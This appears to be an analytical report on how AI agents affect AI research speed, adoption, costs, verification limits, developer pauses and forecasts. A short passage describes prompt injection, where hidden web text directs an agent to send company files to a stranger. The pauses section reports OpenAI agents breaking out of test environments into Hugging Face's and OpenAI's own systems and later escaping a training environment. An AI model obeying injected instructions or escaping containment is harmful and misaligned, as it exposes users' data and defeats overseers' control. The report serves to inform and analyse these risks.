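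The 3.1 ratio measures how much the agents work, so it should not be read as a fourfold increase in research staff. Agents working alone still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A researcher might also give one problem to three agents and discard two of the answers. Spending is no better as a measure of output, because some scaffolds use up to 40 times as many tokens as others while solving about as many problems. An agent that wastes fewer tokens would help more while lowering the spending figure.

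The growth figures also can't show what would have happened without agents. If researchers delegate work they would otherwise have skipped, use rises quickly but progress hardly changes. If agents remove the main bottleneck, even a little use could speed up progress a great deal. Distinguishing these cases would require a measure of research output, such as METR's comparison of capability scores before and after agents came into use.

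People seem to have supplied most of the important ideas so far. OpenAI's chief scientist credits much of the 2026 gain in pretraining to long-term research, which must have begun before today's agents existed. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forecasts of when it will do so differ widely, and counts of agent-workdays are little help in choosing between them.

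### A direct comparison of agents and people

NanoGPT is a small, public program for training a language model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change anything else in the training recipe. Over 82 records, the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. The models are tiny by commercial standards, but ideas from the contest have spread. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, began there and is now widely used.

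In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare agents with people on cost. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. This assumes that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people, as earlier tests of AI research have generally found.

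To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took about 140 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. After combining this with an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six models then worked alone on the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. Because training times vary from run to run, METR ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The gains claimed by the two older 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in these reruns. The other four, which included GPT-5.2, had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster,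 and GPT-5.5, at about 1%.

| Assumed cost of human work per 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%, more than twice what the best agent found. Once Opus 4.8 had spent $3,300, a company would have done better to hire a person. Running the agent again would mostly find the same improvements.

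The table also shows how much the result depends on the price of human work, which METR thinks it may have set too low. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time adds about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours that the two had reported per record. If other contributors put in similar unrecorded time, the true horizons lie between the last two rows. Agents would then look considerably better, though their total contribution would still be small next to the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the records so far.

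The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas. The maintainer called one of them, a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 devised for the training run, the "coolest one". The rest of the agents' work was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, largely small changes to settings, while people more often find changes to a model's design that also help elsewhere. Some of the agents' tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached a loss of 3.28, worked only because they fitted the exact target.

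The contest also gives a little evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. As the record fell from about three minutes to one and a half, the human work needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same. Contributors had used up the easy ideas, but better tools and experience made up for it. If this held across AI research, even modest help from agents would make progress accelerate for a long time. METR doubts that it holds over a wider range.

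METR concluded that agents working alone had little effect on progress in NanoGPT so far. The result doesn't cover people and agents working together, which is how Anthropic's staff describe most of their own speed-up. It also comes from one small problem, on which OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold wasted many of them, although cheaper runs would barely have changed the size of the improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that newer models could change the result, and METR tested none of the strongest models of late 2026.

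## How quickly are agents being put to use?

Use of agents is growing quickly from a small base, and a minority of users does most of the delegating. Few official surveys count agents separately from other AI, so most of the detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell agents.

### How many firms use agents?

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), by DSIT, the British government's technology department, is one of the few official surveys to cover agents. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 firms with at least five employees. About 16% used some form of AI, and 7% of those used "agentic AI", which is about 1.1% of all firms. The survey counted trials as use, and about one in six agent users was still running a trial, so fewer than 1% of firms had agents in regular use.

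Even that may be too high. The agent figures come from only 59 firms, and 13% of them said they had used agentic AI for more than two years, which would mean they started around the time AutoGPT appeared or earlier. Some were probably thinking of older automation software, and few people in the follow-up interviews knew the term "agentic AI". The figure could also be too low, because the interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not have known what staff were using on their own. Claude Code and Codex were only just appearing at the time, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as a current figure.

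Newer surveys don't count agents separately. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI in the year to spring 2026, and that 28.2% of those used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5.4% of all businesses, but the category includes chatbots that only answer customers' questions. Britain's Office for National Statistics divides AI use into language models, image tools, machine learning and robotics, with no category for agents.

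Use of AI of any kind has mostly grown fast. The share of Canadian firms using it tripled in two years. The ONS found that about 35% of British firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of EU firms of the same size rose from 8.1% to 20% between 2023 and 2025. Over a shorter period, from December 2025 to May 2026, the American share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

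These figures depend heavily on the method. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists estimates of AI use among American firms in late 2025 that run from 18% to 78%. The lowest counts every firm equally, while the highest weights firms by their number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Census data, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. Surveys also differ in whom they ask and what they count as use.

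Most firms that use AI use it only in limited ways. In the British data, only 10% of firms that use AI use it extensively. In the American data, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help workers with their tasks. So a firm can count as an AI user without handing a whole job to an agent.

### Who does the delegating?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people used OpenAI's Codex, which now handles office work as well as programming. It treats Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational, though the division is rough. In one week of June, the model used an outside tool in 60% of Codex exchanges and 22% of ChatGPT exchanges.

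| June 2026 | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text the models produced | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once that week | 36% | 33% | 89% |

The second row measures text in tokens, which is a poor guide to how much work people delegate. Codex's 63.3% share for company accounts comes from 17.3% of their users, who averaged about ten times as much text in Codex as the average company user generated in ChatGPT. Agents write a lot of code and many intermediate steps, much of which may never reach a finished product. The average engineer with a company account gets 27% of their AI text from Codex, although Codex produces 88% of the total for engineers. For legal staff, the figures are 1.9% and 17.6%.

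Growth has been fastest outside programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and June, weekly Codex users at companies grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, but only fivefold in engineering. The legal and sales multiples are so large partly because few lawyers and salespeople used Codex at first. Coding and operating computer systems still account for nearly three quarters of messages to agents. The Next Web points out that every figure in the Codex study comes from a company with a financial reason to promote the product.

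Software also leads in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made by Anthropic's business customers' agents. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, exceeded a few per cent. Counting tool calls favours software, because fixing one bug can involve dozens of file edits while sending a reminder takes a single call.

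Among the eight sectors OpenAI ranked in mid-2026, professional and scientific services had the highest Codex adoption and manufacturing had the lowest. In DSIT's survey, however, reported use of agentic AI among British firms that used AI or planned to was highest in the group that combines farming, mining, manufacturing and energy, at 12%, compared with 10% in information and communication. The survey included so few agent users that this could be chance, or manufacturers may have counted automated machinery as agentic AI.

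### How much do people hand over?

People still make most of the decisions about what an agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, the user made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about ten actions per prompt.

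The work also changed over those seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Users rated as beginners in the subject reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or above. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because the classifier rated expertise from the same transcripts, and someone whose session is going well may look more expert.

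Users are also asking for bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users made at least one request that would take an estimated eight hours or more. The latest figure is 25.6%. These figures don't show whether the agent succeeded.

The product affects how much people delegate, even when the model is the same. In its June *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Among conversations with Sonnet models, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. For blog posts, the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

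### How long do agents run unattended?

Anthropic's autonomy study timed each Claude Code run from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Only the longest runs grew much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

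Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest runs lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that growing trust and product improvements also mattered. This smooth growth is better evidence than a comparison of these run lengths with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of almost five hours, which can't show an overhang because the horizon measures how long tasks take people. But mistakes on a benchmark do no harm, and agents do much worse on real requests than on benchmarks, so part of the overhang is reasonable caution.

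Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise in automatic approval may be because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

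Claude Code can also stop by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

Approval rates have since become a weaker sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, would replace step-by-step approval on most subscription plans. Many users now give their agents more freedom by leaving the settings unchanged.

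In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls by business customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. About 0.8% of calls (roughly 8,000) appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call individually, so these estimates can miss a human review that happens later.

On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees in the top 1% had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

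### What holds firms back?

The most common reason firms give for not using AI is that they see no need for it. In Canada, 40% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. In research by the UK government's DSIT, 71% of firms cited a lack of identified uses. Among firms that do have a use in mind, more reported significant barriers to agentic AI (32%) than to text tools (18%).

**Checking the result.** Suppose a job takes a person *T* minutes, the agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the person redoes every failure, the job takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average. The agent saves time only if

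*c* < *pT*.

If an agent gets a two-hour contract review right 80% of the time, delegating it saves a lawyer time if checking the result takes under 96 minutes. But to be sure the agent hasn't missed a clause, the lawyer may have to read the whole contract, which could take nearly as long as doing the review. By contrast, a programmer with good tests can often check a change in a few minutes.

**Connecting the agent to existing systems.** To draft a renewal offer, an agent needs the customer's current details and past proposals, which may be in different programs with different permissions. If an employee has to find and paste them in, the agent may save little time. In Claude Code, 12% of the agent's own stops were to request missing passwords or access, and 32% of users' interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Connections also need maintenance. The OECD (2026)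 lists maintenance costs, lack of time and lack of skills among the obstacles to digital tools, based on a non-representative survey of over 2,000 small firms in 12 countries.

**Responsibility for errors.** In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. An agent can act as well as give information, so it could issue the wrong refund to thousands of people before anyone noticed. Eurostat's survey found that uncertainty about legal consequences was one of the main barriers to adoption for European firms, after lack of skills.

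**Hostile instructions.** An agent comparing suppliers might open a web page with hidden text that tells it to send company files to a stranger. The model may follow that text as if it came from the user. Anthropic scans web pages, files and other tool results for such instructions before the model sees them. Scans can miss some, so a careful firm also limits what the agent may open and send, which makes the agent less useful. Statistics Canada found that cybersecurity and privacy were the most common barrier to AI use, reported by 30% of businesses with 100 or more employees and 11.6% of those with fewer than five. The question covered all security worries, not just hidden instructions.

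### Are governments' targets realistic?

China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, calls for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Because one rate covers both devices and agents, sales of phones and computers with built-in AI could meet much of the target even if firms delegated little work to agents. Without a separate count for agents, a high figure in 2027 would be weak evidence of their use.

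If the target refers to the share of firms using AI, reaching 70% by 2027 would require far faster growth than any of the Western surveys show. The share of British firms using AI has risen by about eight percentage points a year since late 2023. At that pace, it would take about four more years to go from 35% to 70%, even counting AI of any kind.

The European Union aims for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, data analysis or AI by 2030. Many firms could qualify through cloud computing alone, so this target is also a poor guide to the use of agents. The British government wants AI embedded across the economy but accepts that intensive adoption is still some way off.

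American firms' plans suggest slow growth in AI use. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government paper summarised by TechInformed. Bonney and colleagues report that about 22% expected to be using it by the autumn. These figures count firms, so they would miss a rapid rise in use within firms that already use AI.

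### Do institutions or abilities set the pace?

Some people expect organisations to slow the adoption of agents, however good the models become. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, written in May 2026 after METR's result for Mythos Preview, argues that a new record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand control to agents. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with electric motors. Early electrified factories replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came decades later, when firms rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

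Johnston and colleagues argue that ability alone does not decide adoption, because use differs greatly among people with the same model, both between OpenAI's staff and its customers and from one customer to another. In June, the 10% of firms that used AI most generated 8.3 times as much text per user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January, although both groups had access to the same models.

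These comparisons don't account for differences in the work. OpenAI employs many programmers and researchers, doesn't limit their use of agents, and builds the product itself. The firms at the top may have more work that suits agents. The widening gap could also come partly from longer runs that produce more text without proportionally more useful work.

The opposite view is that once agents are good enough, firms find ways round the obstacles. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but it produced about 20% of their AI text by early April and about 75% within another month. Rebuilding a factory takes much longer, and Johnston and colleagues note that trying out a new digital workflow is cheap. But OpenAI was also running training sessions at the time, so it is unclear whether better tools or the training contributed more to the increase. Some workers elsewhere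 also start using AI before their employers do. In the ONS data, 55% of employed people use AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms.

According to the checking formula, which view is likely to be right depends on how long the work takes to check. If a one-hour job takes 40 minutes to check, an agent with a 50% success rate wastes time, but one with a 90% success rate saves some, so better models alone can make delegation worthwhile. If checking takes the full hour, delegation saves no time at any success rate as long as somebody checks everything. Use then depends on faster checks, or on when managers, insurers and courts will accept unchecked work.

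Even inside OpenAI, where the other obstacles to using agents are smallest, the agents' failure rates show that ability is still a limit. Most other firms haven't reached that limit yet, because their agents lack access to the files they need or their staff haven't tried delegating to them.

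## What could slow progress?

Four things could slow the development of agents: too little computing power, too little money, too few tasks whose results can be checked reliably, and a decision to go slower. The lack of checkable tasks already holds agents back in work such as planning. Shortages of computing power and money could start to hold them back around 2028 if spending keeps growing at its recent rate. Developers also chose to slow down several times in 2026, for weeks at a time, but these slowdowns probably delayed progress by less time than they lasted.

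### Computing power, chips and electricity

Reinforcement learning, experiments and paying customers now create more demand for a leading company's chips than a single pretraining run does. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed, would have occupied all of OpenAI's 2025 chips for only four or five days. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

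The largest developers could keep growing for a short time by taking over chips that other companies are using. If the top five American developers' use of chips grows fourfold a year, they would be using all the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 in about six months. Growth after that depends on new chips and data centres, which companies have to order long in advance.

Electricity may become the tighter limit. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If its computing power triples every year, as its budget did in 2026, and chips become 40% more efficient each year, it would need about 9 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and 19 by the end of 2028, roughly the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. Power plants and grid connections often take longer than two years to build, so the largest developers could run short of electricity by about 2028.

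Better methods could push that date back. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up even without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage would slow the search for methods that save computing power.

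### Money

The cost of an agent run can grow much faster than its length, because the scaffold sends the model the whole text again in every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over a 10-round run and about 5 million over a 100-round run, which is 92 times as many. Bills grow more slowly than this because providers charge less for text the model has just read, and the context window limits how much text the model can read at once. Failed runs also add to the cost. An agent that succeeds half the time needs an average of two runs for each success, and somebody has to check every run.

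By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, infers that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are still hesitant. At the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled work, $7,000 buys about 47 hours of a person's time, so a customer paying list prices would need the agents to do nearly six people's daily work to justify the bill.

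Prices per token are a poor guide to these costs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the earlier price per token but costs far less per task, so it must finish a task with well under 40% of the tokens.

Revenue kept up with spending at least until the summer. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year and computing costs of roughly $90 billion, which left little for salaries and other expenses. Anthropic's computing costs have slightly more than quadrupled each year since 2023. At that rate they would reach about $170 billion a year by autumn 2027 and $700 billion by autumn 2028, nearly as much as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together are investing in 2026. Customers would pay that much only if agents took over much of the work people are now paid to do, and most firms have barely started delegating work to them.

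Investors can cover a funding gap for a time. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would pay for two years of computing at the present rate of spending, but only about 11 months if spending keeps growing as it has.

Companies also have to order computing power before they know what they will earn. A company that earns $20 billion and expects $200 billion next year might order $120 billion of computing. If its revenue only triples, to $60 billion, it owes twice what it earns. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* gives this danger as the reason Anthropic invests more cautiously than its chief executive's predictions would suggest. Fear of overspending can slow progress slightly, even while money is still plentiful.

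A shortage would probably affect other products before agents. When OpenAI fell behind, it wound down its video app Sora, its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney, and moved resources to Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. OpenAI's revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers in July.

### Tasks with a trustworthy check

Reinforcement learning favours the attempts that score best, so it depends on the scores being right. Suppose a grader judges each attempt correctly with probability *q*. A good attempt then passes with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so the average gap between them shrinks from 1 to 2*q* − 1. Picking out a gap that small from random noise takes about

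1 / (2*q* − 1)²

times as many attempts. A good set of tests is right nearly every time and adds almost nothing. A grader who is right 75% of the time makes the model need about four times as many attempts, and one who is right 60% of the time makes it need 25 times as many.

Experts often disagree about whether work is good enough. In METR's review of code, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and people probably disagree more about strategy memos. Shared tastes are a worse problem because, unlike random disagreement, they don't average out. If graders tend to prefer long, confident memos, extra training only makes the model better at writing them.

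Slow feedback also makes training harder. Tests can score a code change in a minute, but a product strategy may take a year to succeed or fail, and by then the developer has replaced the model. The outcome also depends on competitors, luck and other people's work, so it is hard to tell which of the agent's decisions were good. A developer can reset a virtual computer to let an agent attempt the same bug eight times, but cannot restart a negotiation with a real customer. A second model can play the customer, though the agent may then learn to persuade that model rather than real customers.

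The cost of expert graders is a smaller obstacle. If experts charge $150 an hour and spend an hour grading each attempt, a group of eight attempts costs $1,200 to grade and 10,000 groups cost $12 million. A leading developer could easily afford this, but it would need 80,000 hours of experts' time, and experts would still dispute some of the scores.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the need for verification is a concern but expects skills learned on checkable work to carry over to work that is harder to check. Zvi mostly agrees, though models do less well outside what they trained on. Zvi also thinks there is more checkable work than it seems, because many big jobs have checkable parts. For instance, software can check that the figures in a market report match their sources and that the sums add up, even if nobody can quickly check whether the recommendation is wise.

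METR's November tests partly support both sides, since models had got better at designing evaluations but still produced none that researchers found useful. So this limit already slows progress on judgement, but it is unlikely to slow progress on coding soon, because developers can generate new programming tasks automatically.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, staff temporarily shut down the service it used for training. They restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while staff searched the research environments for weaknesses and extended their monitoring. Some other research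 continued. Most of the computation used during this period by Astra, the strongest class of model, went to testing the new safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computation allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

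Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computation in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The restriction freed about 15% of the total, but other models took up about 13%, so overall use fell by only about 2%. Pausing one class of model mostly moves the chips to other work unless total use is also limited. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the chips that new controls free up.

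Research may still have slowed by more than 2%, since staff presumably had reasons to prefer Astra. If the replacement work was half as useful per chip, the loss was closer to 9%. The evidence also covers only one week, right after a period when most Astra computation went to safety testing, so a pause in ordinary research could have a different effect.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Its leaders say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

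### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its parameters. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't gone far enough by January. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

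Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay of the run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to go public. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, which is some evidence that the company did postpone the run.

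The delay probably affects Anthropic's position more than the date when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can fall behind its rivals while the industry hardly slows.

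Lifland expects more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop its successors for a set time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, with exemptions for safety and security work, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
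| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Waiting periods interrupt the feedback from each AI model to the next, so the delays add up over several generations. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the one for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every small model improvement. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

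### Limits on capability

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. No developer would cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The main measure would be perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

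A limit of this kind could take effect soon. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.9 to 0.761 in roughly a year. At that pace it would reach 0.70 in about five months, and OpenAI already has a stronger unreleased model. But Constantin notes that OpenAI hasn't proposed where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

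Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Such a limit could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI's August restriction pushed computation to other models. Zvi adds that loss is hard to compare across companies because it depends on the test text and on how each developer divides that text into tokens. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods.

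### Laws

Laws in force mostly require developers to disclose and manage risks, and they don't limit the speed of development. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers of those models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Many of the strongest recent models may fall below that threshold, and McCandlish says it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which the European Union's AI Act already uses to identify general-purpose models that need extra safety work. Such rules can be easy to satisfy on paper. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps a different policy for its real decisions.

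Besides the waiting period, Amodei's proposed federal law would require independent testing and let the government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. He also supports three pending bills on chips, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, which are meant to hold back Chinese developers.

Political support for a slowdown is uncertain. When Amodei first called for one in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, but President Trump rejected it and China's Global Times attacked it as a way to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a slowdown would need China's agreement. But if Chinese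 laboratories stay close mainly by training on the outputs of American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

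## When do forecasters expect the next milestones?

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that nobody will deliberately slow it down. On that assumption, the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. METR's Thomas Kwa used a simpler model and got 2032 for a similar milestone. Academics surveyed in 2023 gave dates of 2047 or later for AI that outperforms people at everything.

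### Extending the trend line

The simplest forecast assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. The horizon has to double 2.6 times from there to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 6.2 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in its original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

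| 50% time horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (spring 2028) |
| One working year | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (summer 2030) |

These dates are meaningful only if the doubling time holds through years in which chips and money may run short and agents may speed up research. Human working time must also remain a sensible measure of difficulty well beyond 30 hours, where researchers have almost no timed tasks. An error in the starting point would matter less. If the true horizon is 14 hours instead of 27, every date moves later by one doubling, or 3.6 to 7 months, while switching between the two doubling times moves the working-year date by 21 months.

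More reliable agents would take longer. The latest measured 80% horizon was about four hours, for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Reaching a working month would take 5.4 more doublings, which would happen in late 2027 at the fast rate and in mid-2029 at the slow one.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easy-to-verify tasks than on the internal ones, which amounts to 19 to 21 months of progress even at the fast rate. METR's newest tasks also have checkable answers, so the factor of 20 may be smaller for them.

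Outside benchmarks, the dates are later. The horizon for requests from OpenAI's research staff was about 2.2 hours in October and had been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in spring 2029. For computer use, the OSWorld 2.0 results imply a horizon of about an hour, three doublings short of a full working day. At METR's two doubling rates, it would reach a full day in autumn 2027 or summer 2028. Those rates are for software tasks, however, and the OSWorld 2.0 results cover too few months to estimate a separate rate for computer use.

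A similar extrapolation in *METR Time Horizons* (2026), made early that year, gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The estimate assumed that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

Simply extending the trend leaves out the effect of agents on their own development. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, includes this effect in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

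The forecasters start by estimating how fast a leading company's computing power and research staff will grow. From these estimates, their model calculates how quickly the company's methods improve. Better methods and larger training runs determine how capable the company's next AI is. That AI then does part of the research, so methods improve faster in the next period. New ideas also get harder to find and the supply of chips is limited, which slows this feedback loop. Many of the parameters are guesses, so the forecasters run the model many times with values drawn from a range and take the median date for each milestone.

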